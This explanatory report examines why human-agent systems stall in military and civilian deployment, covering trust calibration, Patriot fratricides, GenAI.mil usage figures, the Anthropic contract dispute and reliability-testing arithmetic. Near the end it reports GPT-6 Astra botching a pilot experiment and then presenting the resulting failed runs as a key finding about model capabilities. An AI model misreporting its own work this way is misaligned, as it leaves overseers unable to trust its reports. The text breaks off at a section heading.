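# Trust and safety as barriers to deploying human-agent systems in military and organizational settings

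## What human-agent systems are and what trust in them means

A human-agent system is one or more people and one or more agents doing a task together. An agent here means software or a robot that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with some independence from its user. Military writers more often call this kind of system a "human-machine team". Armed forces want such systems to take soldiers out of dangerous jobs and to speed up decisions; civilian organizations use them in medicine, finance and manufacturing. Deployment can fail even when the agent is capable, because the people who work with it may refuse to use it or may follow it when it is wrong, and the organization may be unable to show that people and agent together are safe. Research on cockpits, ships and control rooms, which predates present-day AI, supplied much of the vocabulary for these problems and still supplies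 the working definitions.

### From tools to teams

The more a machine does before anyone looks at the result, the more its user has to take on trust. A tool performs one operation on command, as when an intelligence analyst runs a translation program on a foreign document and reads the output. A decision-support system makes recommendations to a person, who decides what to do. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) describes American plans for software that would process data from sensors across the armed services, help identify a target and recommend a weapon.

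An agent under supervision acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, an arrangement specialists call having a human "on the loop". Most missile-defence systems work this way because missiles arrive faster than an operator can respond. One person or crew may also be responsible for several agents at once. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of a resupply convoy in which soldiers drive the lead truck and driverless trucks follow. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, estimated that such a convoy would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice.

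These labels can exaggerate the human role. If algorithms have gathered, sifted and interpreted the data an officer uses to decide on a strike, much of the decision came before the officer saw anything. Balis and O'Neill therefore call the line between decision support and decision-making a reassuring illusion. They also question scales that rank systems by level of autonomy, because these assume that mental work divides cleanly between person and machine.

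### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Someone who can check every answer without effort, or who loses nothing if an answer is wrong, hardly needs trust.

Other scholars define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See prefer "attitude" because it separates trust from the behavior it influences. They borrow from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. Trust is the attitude in this chain, and reliance is the behavior, such as following the agent, delegating to it, or leaving its work unchecked. Defining trust as the behavior would obscure the other factors that affect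 reliance. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust it but use it anyway because the job leaves no alternative.

Measurements support the distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own reports of how far they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in their behavior. Lee and See cite an earlier experiment in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Many experimenters still infer the attitude from the behavior. Henrique and Santos (2025) do so openly in *Dynamic Trust Calibration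 Using Contextual Bandits*, on the ground that no definitive measure of the attitude exists. This is reasonable for scoring decisions, but less useful to a manager who needs to know why operators have switched an agent off.

Trustworthiness is the agent's actual capacity to do the job under the conditions at hand. An agent can lose that capacity while people continue to trust and rely on it as before. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also report the opposite case, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters for budgets because defense research, as Konaev and colleagues found, has concentrated on efforts to "build trust into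 the system" through features such as reliability and transparency. Engineers can build in trustworthiness that way, but operators will not necessarily trust the system more as a result.

Some critics object to using the word "trust" for machines, because trust between people involves goodwill and the possibility of betrayal, and a machine has no motives. Balis and O'Neill reply that trust in an agent requires only positive expectations about its behavior, with no assumption about its motives. Lee and See add that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. A soldier who trusts a missile battery is therefore partly trusting the people who built it.

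### Three grounds for trust

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the agent does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how the agent works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the current use falls within what they intended.

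A soldier in the lead truck of the convoy might trust the driverless trucks because they have kept their distance for the past 500 miles (performance), because she understands how they detect and respond to obstacles (process), or because the maker designed them for supply runs on roads like this one (purpose). A clean record on dry roads is poor evidence of how the trucks will handle the first snowfall, and some knowledge of the sensors would help her more. But knowing how the sensors generally work, or what the trucks were designed for, would not alert her to a sensor that wore out last week. Research on trust between people suggests that trust is fragile when it has only one basis and steadier when it has several.

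Trust between people tends to start from predictable behavior and end in something like faith, but people can acquire these grounds for trusting automation in the reverse order. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it. A unit may therefore know a new agent by reputation before it has any record of the agent's performance.

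### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for what people do with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report from the US Army's research laboratory, applied the concepts of misuse and disuse to automated aids.

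Operators often have good reason for their disuse of automation. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 1 percent of checks where there is no fault. Over 100,000 checks, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is right that roughly nine in ten alerts are false, but ignoring them will eventually be dangerous.

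Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley observe that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If an operator falls asleep at a monitoring screen, investigators should therefore also examine how the job was designed and by whom.

### Four outcomes, and why averages mislead

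An agent's advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The names in the table come from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023). The percentages come from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The researchers set the AI advice to be right exactly 75 percent of the time. Each percentage is a share of all decisions in the group that saw the advice with no further detail.

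| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | Correct adherence: 50.8% | Detrimental override (underreliance): 24.2% |
| **Agent wrong** | Detrimental adherence (overreliance): 14.1% | Corrective override: 10.9% |

With an agent that acts instead of advising, "accepts" means letting it continue and "rejects" means stepping in.

Two tendencies lead people to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation instead of checking, either by following its advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, connect overreliance with a belief that the system is superior, and underreliance with confidence in one's own ability or a low opinion of the system.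 The final decision alone does not show what caused it. A person who accepts wrong advice may have made the same mistake before seeing it, in which case the agent did not mislead them. Most of the studies they reviewed therefore ask participants to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards.

The table also shows why the average amount of trust is a poor guide. Where there are only two possible answers, the share of correct final decisions is

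*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

where *a* is the share of cases in which the agent is right, *p* the chance that the person accepts right advice, and *q* the chance that the person rejects wrong advice. In the used-car group *p* was 67.8 percent and *q* was 43.8 percent, which gives 61.8 percent correct. Accepting everything would have given 75.

In a hypothetical example, an agent labels twelve vehicles in aerial images as military or civilian and gets eight right. Analysts A and B each accept eight labels, and each would say the agent deserves trust about two thirds of the time. A accepts the eight right labels and corrects the other four, so all twelve final labels are correct. B accepts the four wrong labels and four of the right ones but changes the other four right ones, so only four final labels are correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*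 (2022) presents the same arithmetic in percentages. An analyst who accepted eight labels at random would average between six and seven correct, compared with eight for accepting every label.

In Lee and See's strict sense, calibration is the match between a person's trust and the agent's capability, and on average A and B match it equally well. A's trust also has what they call resolution, meaning that it separates finer levels of capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and shifts with the situation. Later writers tend to call all of this "calibrated trust". For Henrique and Santos, perfect calibration means that the person can tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and only A meets that standard. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss: one from relying too much or too little overall,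 and one from misjudging which cases the agent gets right. Urging B to trust the agent more could raise B's score to eight at most, and getting the last four vehicles right requires some way of spotting the agent's errors.

Even well-calibrated trust may not improve how well a person and an agent perform together. The US National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting results on whether it does, and an analysis in which calibration makes no difference when the person and the agent do well and badly on the same cases. For example, an analyst who cannot read foggy images gains little from knowing that the agent also fails in fog.

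Rejecting a correct answer and acting on a wrong one are not equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) deals with community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. In missile defence, rejecting a correct answer can be the worse error because, as Balis and O'Neill note, the risk of responding late or not at all may exceed the risk of an occasional accident. An organization has to decide which error it fears more before it can define good reliance.

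### Safety of the agent and safety of the combination

An agent can meet its specification in every test and still be part of an unsafe system, because the system includes a person with limited time and attention. Lee and See describe an Airbus A320 whose pilots were meant to be the safeguard but trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control, even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. A safety case that relies on a human backup needs evidence that the human will notice the failure, understand it and act in time.

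Adding a person does not always fix a faulty agent either. After an American Patriot missile shot down a friendly aircraft, the military put people back into part of the decision loop, but Balis and O'Neill record that another friendly aircraft was still shot down. The problem extends beyond weapons. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination can also be safer than the agent alone when people catch the errors that matter. Testing the agent by itself cannot show which will happen.

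### Whose trust matters

Balis and O'Neill argue that military AI needs trust at every level, from operators and commanders to political leaders and the public. These people make different decisions. The operator decides, case by case, whether to follow the agent, step in or switch it off. The commander, or in a company the manager, decides whether to assign the agent to a mission or department, which tasks to give it and how many people will supervise it. An approving official decides whether the evidence and argument that the system is fit and safe for a stated use (its assurance) justify releasing it. The public decides less directly, through votes, purchases and protest, whether an institution may use such a system at all.

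People in different roles also judge an agent from different evidence. An operator sees its performance every day, an official reads test reports, and most other people depend on reputation. Hearsay can influence operators too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumor that understated the false alarm rate cancelled the effect. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people trusted AI more than older people did, so the soldiers who operate an agent may be more willing to accept it than the officers who must assign it. Balis and O'Neill noted in 2022 that public acceptance of self-driving cars remained low, even though the cars were likely to prove safer than human drivers.

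## Finding out what is holding a deployment back

When an agent does well in a demonstration but never enters daily use, each person involved tends to explain the delay by the part of the process they saw. An engineer may blame timid users, a user may blame bad software, and a lawyer may blame the contract. A wrong diagnosis wastes effort because each problem needs a different remedy. Training users will not help if the system is waiting for test results, and more testing will not help if two organizations disagree about who may set the system's limits.

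### Four obstacles and their signs

Trust and safety can hold up a deployment in four ways, and each leaves a different trace in an organization's records.

| Obstacle | Sign | Look-alike to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Users avoid the agent | People have permission and know how to reach it, but logs show little use or much work done over again by hand | No access, no instructions, or no task that suits the agent |
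| Users rely on it too much for it to be safe | Use is high, and people correct far fewer outputs than the agent's error rate would predict | An error rate that has fallen since the last test |
| Officials cannot establish that it is safe | Users want it, but it is waiting for test results, a security approval or the explanation of an accident | An approval queue that is just as long for ordinary software |
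| The parties disagree about who controls it or answers for it | It works, but negotiators are stuck on limits, liability or the right to intervene | A dispute about price |

Usage logs can reveal avoidance, but someone also has to talk to the people who do not appear in them. Overreliance is harder to see because people use the system heavily and are content with it. Suppose tests show that an agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 reports, and staff reviewers send back 2. Even if both were faulty, 8 faulty reports went out. An organization that has never measured the error rate cannot make this comparison and may mistake high usage for success until there is an accident.

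One obstacle can also lead to another. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and that they bypass systems they do not trust. An official who skips a test to save a month could therefore lose far more time when operators avoid the system.

A simple check is to imagine the suspected obstacle gone. If every user trusted the agent completely but it still couldn't go into service because it lacked a network connection, the distrust may be real, but it is not what is holding the agent back.

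### Data, networks, procurement and staff

Many delays have nothing to do with trust. An agent needs data it can read, a network that reaches its users, a contract, and staff who can keep it running. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and that some of its costliest programs are postponing milestones. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) concludes that the Army needs better schedule and cost information to extend its new battlefield network. An agent that depends on that network may have to wait for it, even if soldiers trust the agent.

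Some explanations mix the two kinds of cause. An account on a George Washington University website lists procurement, ethics and personnel among the problems that had hindered the Pentagon's AI efforts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a similar list in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*: data sharing, authority to operate, test and evaluation, and contracting. An authority to operate is the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network.

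Data sharing and contracting can delay any software, but test and evaluation is how an armed force finds out whether a system is safe. A delay in testing may mean that officials lack the evidence they need, or only that the testers have too much work. Comparing the delay with that for ordinary software helps to distinguish the two. If a payroll program waits as long for testing as an agent does, adding testers may help more than a new safety argument.

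### Patriot: too much reliance, then restriction

Overreliance on the Patriot missile batteries that American forces took to Iraq in 2003 led to restrictions. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado after the system classified the aircraft as a missile, and both crew members died. On April 2, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, even though people were again making some of the decisions.

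In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot's record. It judged all nine of the system's engagements of ballistic missiles successful and traced the fratricides, meaning attacks on one's own side, to three weaknesses: poor equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, little access to data from other sensors, and operating procedures suited to a different war. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, so the system was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software. In Iraq there were about 41,000 allied sorties and nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view of some 60 batteries, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur.

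The task force recommended giving operators more control, along with the software, displays and training they would need to exercise it. Safety concerns changed how crews operated Patriot, but the Army kept using it in the war because the missile threat was real.

### SWORDS: deployed but unused

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun. A soldier steered it and fired the gun by remote control, so the robot had little independence. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007 but never authorized their use in combat.

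In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground-force programs, told a robotics conference that the robot's gun had moved when nobody intended it to. He added that after one really bad accident, it could be 10 or 20 years before anyone tried again. Press reports then claimed that the Army had withdrawn the robots because they were out of control. *Popular Mechanics*, which had helped start the story, corrected it within days after speaking to the program office and the manufacturer, Foster-Miller. The robots were still in Iraq. The known cases of uncommanded movement had occurred before the Army certified the robot as safe in 2006. They were caused by a loose wire, a broken solder joint, and a motor that overheated and shut down on a slope during a long test. Foster-Miller had since doubled up the wiring and the solder.

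SWORDS had passed its safety certification, and its makers had traced and repaired the known faults, but the Army still did not let it fight. This suggests that officials would not accept the remaining risk. It is weak evidence that soldiers distrusted the robot, although writers often cite it that way. A system's logs cannot show whether soldiers would have chosen to use it if their commanders did not permit them to.

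### The strategy of January 2026

In its AI strategy of January 9, the Department of War (2026) (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend.

The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Its targets include data sharing, contracting and hiring, but also test and evaluation, certification and authorities to operate. The strategy aimed to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to office software, had six months to hold a first demonstration with real users. The strategy called for measuring these efforts by speed of deployment,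 usage and effect on the mission.

A waiver can remove a data-sharing or contracting obstacle, but waiving a test ends the wait without answering the questions the test would have settled. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, but they criticize the Pentagon for not expanding its evaluation capacity, workforce and legal staff to match. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February.

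Security approval still caused delays under the new strategy. The Pentagon announced on February 9 that OpenAI's ChatGPT would join its internal AI platform (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*). In June, OpenAI expected it to launch there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Staff got access on August 31, nearly seven months after the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported "months of security testing" between the announcement and the launch. ChatGPT was approved at Impact Level 5, which covers systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. This was a safety delay in a narrow sense, because the approval concerns data protection, and a system that meets that standard can still draft inaccurate reports.

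The seven pace-setting projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 9. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status, but this is too sweeping for at least some of them. The internal AI platform already had well over a million users. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, troops in Florida had sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks in January as part of the drone-swarm project. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* listed a second event for June 22 to 26. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) claims on its *Organization* web page that the swarm project took new drone capabilities from development to fielded use in 90 days. None of this shows that all seven projects gave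 their required demonstrations. The department had also given no reason for any delay when Kane and Chaudhry wrote, so the missed deadline is not evidence that distrust or safety concerns were to blame.

### GenAI.mil: rapid use, unknown reliability

The internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini models. It is available to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, which makes it a very large test of whether military staff will use AI. The first reactions were mixed. A senior officer told DefenseScoop (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*) that staff in one Army office saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" and wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the platform until he had clear instructions about which tasks it was for. Others worried about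 who could see their prompts, or complained that it did less than an older military chatbot that was closing down. But an infantry corporal used it to write standard procedures for his company and earned praise from his superiors.

These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, so they cannot show how common avoidance was. But they do show that distrust of the answers was mixed with a lack of training and rules. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said only 80,000 people had used AI in December because staff did not know where to find it, what it was for or what the rules allowed. By June, he said, 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using it every day.

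That growth supports much of his explanation, since easier access would have done little if the workforce had been determined to stay away. But the usage figures need to be read with care. Two weeks after Michael spoke, the CDAO (2026) announced that just over 1.6 million people had *ever* used the platform. If 1.5 million used it every day, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever tried it were daily users. The CDAO's website also reports that the first million users entered nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 each. The platform passed a million users within about two months, so the average was probably less than one prompt per user a day.

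The percentage growth is also less impressive than it looks, because the 1,775 percent rise, from 80,000 to 1.5 million, is measured from the month the platform opened. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI in June.

The September figure is better because it is a weekly count, which leaves out people who tried the platform once in the winter and never returned. An official reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). At the same time, officials spoke of about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). Two million is well over half of the workforce, and some of the rest have little need for a chatbot. Jacob Glassman,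 a senior research official, pointed out in April that the department employs many mechanics.

Use on this scale shows that avoidance did not hold GenAI.mil back for long, but not that staff trust the platform. Hegseth had told every member of the department to work AI into their daily routine. Glassman said that staff cuts and the war with Iran had left people short of time, and in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) he described the workforce as "pressurized to use it".

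Counts of agents are even less certain than counts of users. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. An unnamed Pentagon source cited by the Potomac Officers Club gave the same number but said it took five weeks. In May the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in written testimony to Congress, put the number "deployed" at over 60,000 (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Six weeks later the CDAO announced "hundreds of thousands". Either the total had more than tripled or the officials were counting different things. The testimony's lower figure for deployed agents is safer to use, because an employee can create an agent in an afternoon, try it once and forget it. Even that figure does not show how many agents people rely on.

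It is unclear how often the platform is wrong and how often its users notice. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported that the department had disclosed neither error rates nor an assessment of quality. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all of the efficiency gains and offered an anecdote about a short-handed team that used GenAI.mil to produce its best report to Congress in five years. Michael cited a report that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Whether that is a real saving depends partly on how many of the five hours staff spend checking the report.

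Training has also lagged behind use. By May the department had trained about 30,000 people, one for every 40 users. Much of the work is routine, such as emails and award citations, where a mistake may do little harm. But Stanley told Congress that agents on the platform were also giving real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Judging by the public evidence, GenAI.mil was deployed before anyone had shown how reliable it was for the work it was given. The published figures don't show how much users over-rely on it.

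### Whether airmen will trust agents

Success with office software is little evidence of whether a pilot will fly beside an armed drone. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Air Force's plans for agents depended on winning over leaders and operators, which would take new doctrine, training and permissions. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in July Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, similarly thought simulations and exercises would be the key to operators' trust in the semi-autonomous jets meant to accompany crewed fighters.

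Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, told a conference in September that an airman with seconds to stop a drone attack must be confident that the weapon will work. He wanted people to begin inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). Hiatt has an interest in that outcome because Epirus makes counter-drone weapons.

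All three men may be right, but they are predicting a problem, and none of them cites a trial in which airmen had a working agent and declined to use it. The need for new permissions is also separate from trust, because an airman who fully trusts an agent still cannot use it without authority. The Air Force would learn more from its exercises by recording how often crews hand a task to the agent when they are free to choose, and how often they take it back.

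### Who controls the agent: the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was over control of how the models could be used. Claude was due to join GenAI.mil along with the other commercial models. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for any purpose its leaders considered lawful, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The January strategy had made this a general rule, calling for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work and for "any lawful use" language in every AI contract within 180 days.

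The Pentagon's position has a practical basis, since a commander cannot easily plan around a supplier that may forbid a lawful mission. But the law may permit uses that the supplier considers unsafe or wrong, and a contract is one of its few ways to prevent them. Further testing could not have settled this disagreement. The military was already using Claude, including for targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

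The department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge ruled that the designation and the actions against the company were "illegal and baseless". The ruling did not settle who should set the limits in the next contract.

The dispute delayed one supplier far more than it delayed military AI as a whole. It derailed the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, but Gemini was already there, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined by the end of August. Kane and Chaudhry write that the number of suppliers of advanced models approved for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on May 1. The dispute may have sped up that expansion, which gave the department more models to evaluate without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

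Controlling an agent also raises the question of who answers for what it does. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, observes that a person who takes up a post becomes answerable for it, but an agent does not. He concludes that commanders must answer for every authority they give an agent and every risk it creates, and that units should run models they control. Running its own model would free a unit from a supplier's limits but leave it with more of the testing.

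### Civilian organizations: stated distrust and actual use

Federal agencies report obstacles that have more to do with rules and resources than with reluctant users. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), auditors asked officials at 12 agencies, including the Department of Defense, about the challenges of using and managing generative AI, and sorted the answers by frequency. Officials at ten agencies said existing federal policy, such as data privacy rules, could be an obstacle. They also mentioned technical resources, budgets and difficulty keeping their own policies up to date. The auditors did not ask specifically about agents, and a count of the challenges officials mention does not show which one caused a particular delay.

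In the same audit, eleven of the agencies had public inventories of their AI projects, and the generative AI uses listed in them rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The agencies do not seem to have been avoiding generative AI, but more than half of the 282 uses were still being considered, bought or developed and had yet to reach daily users.

Surveys of companies address more directly why agents stay in pilots, though small differences in wording change the results. In mid-2025 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries and found that 23 percent worked for organizations that were scaling up an agent system *somewhere* in the business, and another 39 percent for organizations experimenting with agents. Capgemini, another consulting firm, surveyed 1,500 executives at large companies the same year and found that only 2 percent of the companies had deployed agents *at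 scale*. A company extending one agent across one department could count towards McKinsey's figure but not Capgemini's.

Capgemini also found that the share of executives who trusted fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43 to 27 percent in a year. That figure reflects what executives said about agents that work without supervision. An executive who would never allow such an agent may still approve one that needs a person's permission before each payment. Both surveys relied on what respondents said about their own organizations, and both firms sell advice on adopting AI. Neither survey can show that distrust kept a given pilot from growing. A company can test this by giving one department the agent, the training and clear permission to use it, and then counting who still does the work by hand.

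## Establishing how far the agent can be relied on

Nobody can judge whether people trust an agent too much or too little without knowing its error rate, which the Pentagon has not published for GenAI.mil. An organization should therefore test the agent by itself before testing it with people. A manager should learn from the results how often the agent fails, in which conditions, and whether anyone would notice the failures.

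### Defining the task and scoring each condition

A task such as "support the planning staff" is too vague to test. A testable definition states what information the agent will receive, which tools it may use, how long it has, what conditions it will work in and what counts as success. The definition of success is easy to get wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes an experiment in which software took 10 seconds to produce a plan for attacking a target, while a human took 16 minutes. But some of the software's plans called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, and those plans would still have passed a test that scored only speed and completeness.

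An average over all conditions can hide the same kind of weakness. Suppose an agent identifies vehicles correctly in 98 percent of clear images and 58 percent of cloudy ones. If 90 percent of the test images are clear, it scores 94 percent overall. A unit that works under cloud half the time would get 78 percent accuracy from the same agent.

Overall scores for general-purpose models have this problem too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A manager who used the overall ranking to choose an agent for writing software would have picked the weaker model.

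Three kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, and day or night already make 24 combinations of conditions, and few organizations can test an agent thoroughly in all of them. They can concentrate their testing on the combinations where a failure would do the most damage, or restrict the agent to the combinations they have tested. An agent that has proved reliable only in clear daylight can still be useful if somebody makes sure it isn't used in other conditions.

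### Repeating the same task

Agents built on generative models can respond differently to the same request, so one success shows that an agent can do a task but not how often it will. Testers need to run each task several times and look at the pattern of results as well as the average.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks, five times each. Agent C succeeds every time on eight tasks and never on the other two. Agent D succeeds four times out of five on every task. Both average 80 percent, but a manager can avoid giving C the two tasks it always fails, while D might fail at any task. If D has an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt, it will get a given task right five times in a row only 33 percent of the time.

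Running D twice and comparing the answers will expose many of its mistakes, because it seldom makes the same one on every attempt. C may give the same wrong answer each time, so agreement between its runs would not show that the answer is right.

Outsiders often cannot check how consistently an agent performs. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of the systems, but for only 38 percent had they released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a particular run. A buyer can ask for those records in the contract.

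### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent is right 99 percent of the time at each of 50 independent steps, the chance that it finishes without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. To finish 95 percent of such tasks without an error, it would have to be right about 99.9 percent of the time at each step.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that none are fixed. If the agent or its software tools fix half the errors, the remaining error rate is 0.5 percent per step, and about 78 percent of jobs end without an uncorrected error.

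Clustered errors change the result more. Suppose one job in ten is difficult, and the agent errs at 10 percent of the steps in those jobs and at none in the rest. It is still right at 99 percent of steps on average, but about 90 percent of jobs finish without an error, while nearly all of the difficult ones go wrong. The 61 percent figure would understate the success rate for the whole workload and greatly overstate it for the difficult jobs.

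The estimate can also overstate the agent's reliability. If testers measured the 99 percent on short tasks, it may not hold at the fortieth step of a long one, when the agent has more material to keep track of. The formula is useful for a first estimate, but a manager who plans to hand over whole jobs should test the agent on them from start to finish.

### How many clean trials are enough

An agent that has not failed in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials would pass without a failure less than 5 percent of the time.

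If an agent completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* unless *n* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Thirty clean trials therefore support a claim of less than one failure in 10, while a claim of less than one in 1,000 requires about 3,000. To complete 3,000 within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, testers would need to run 100 clean trials a day. If officials wanted the same assurance for each of 24 combinations of weather, terrain and light, they would need about 72,000 clean trials.

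A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would then need about 4,700 trials. Testers cannot discard the failure and wait for a clean run of 3,000. If engineers fix the fault or the supplier updates the system, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models change too often for the old military practice of testing a system once and then deploying it indefinitely to work.

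The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if failures depend mainly on the scenario, those runs provide about as much evidence as 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10 percent.

Testers must also recognize every failure, which is hardest with silent failures, where the output is plausible and there is no warning. If they notice only 80 percent of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from tests on Epoch's own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

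### Comparing confidence with accuracy

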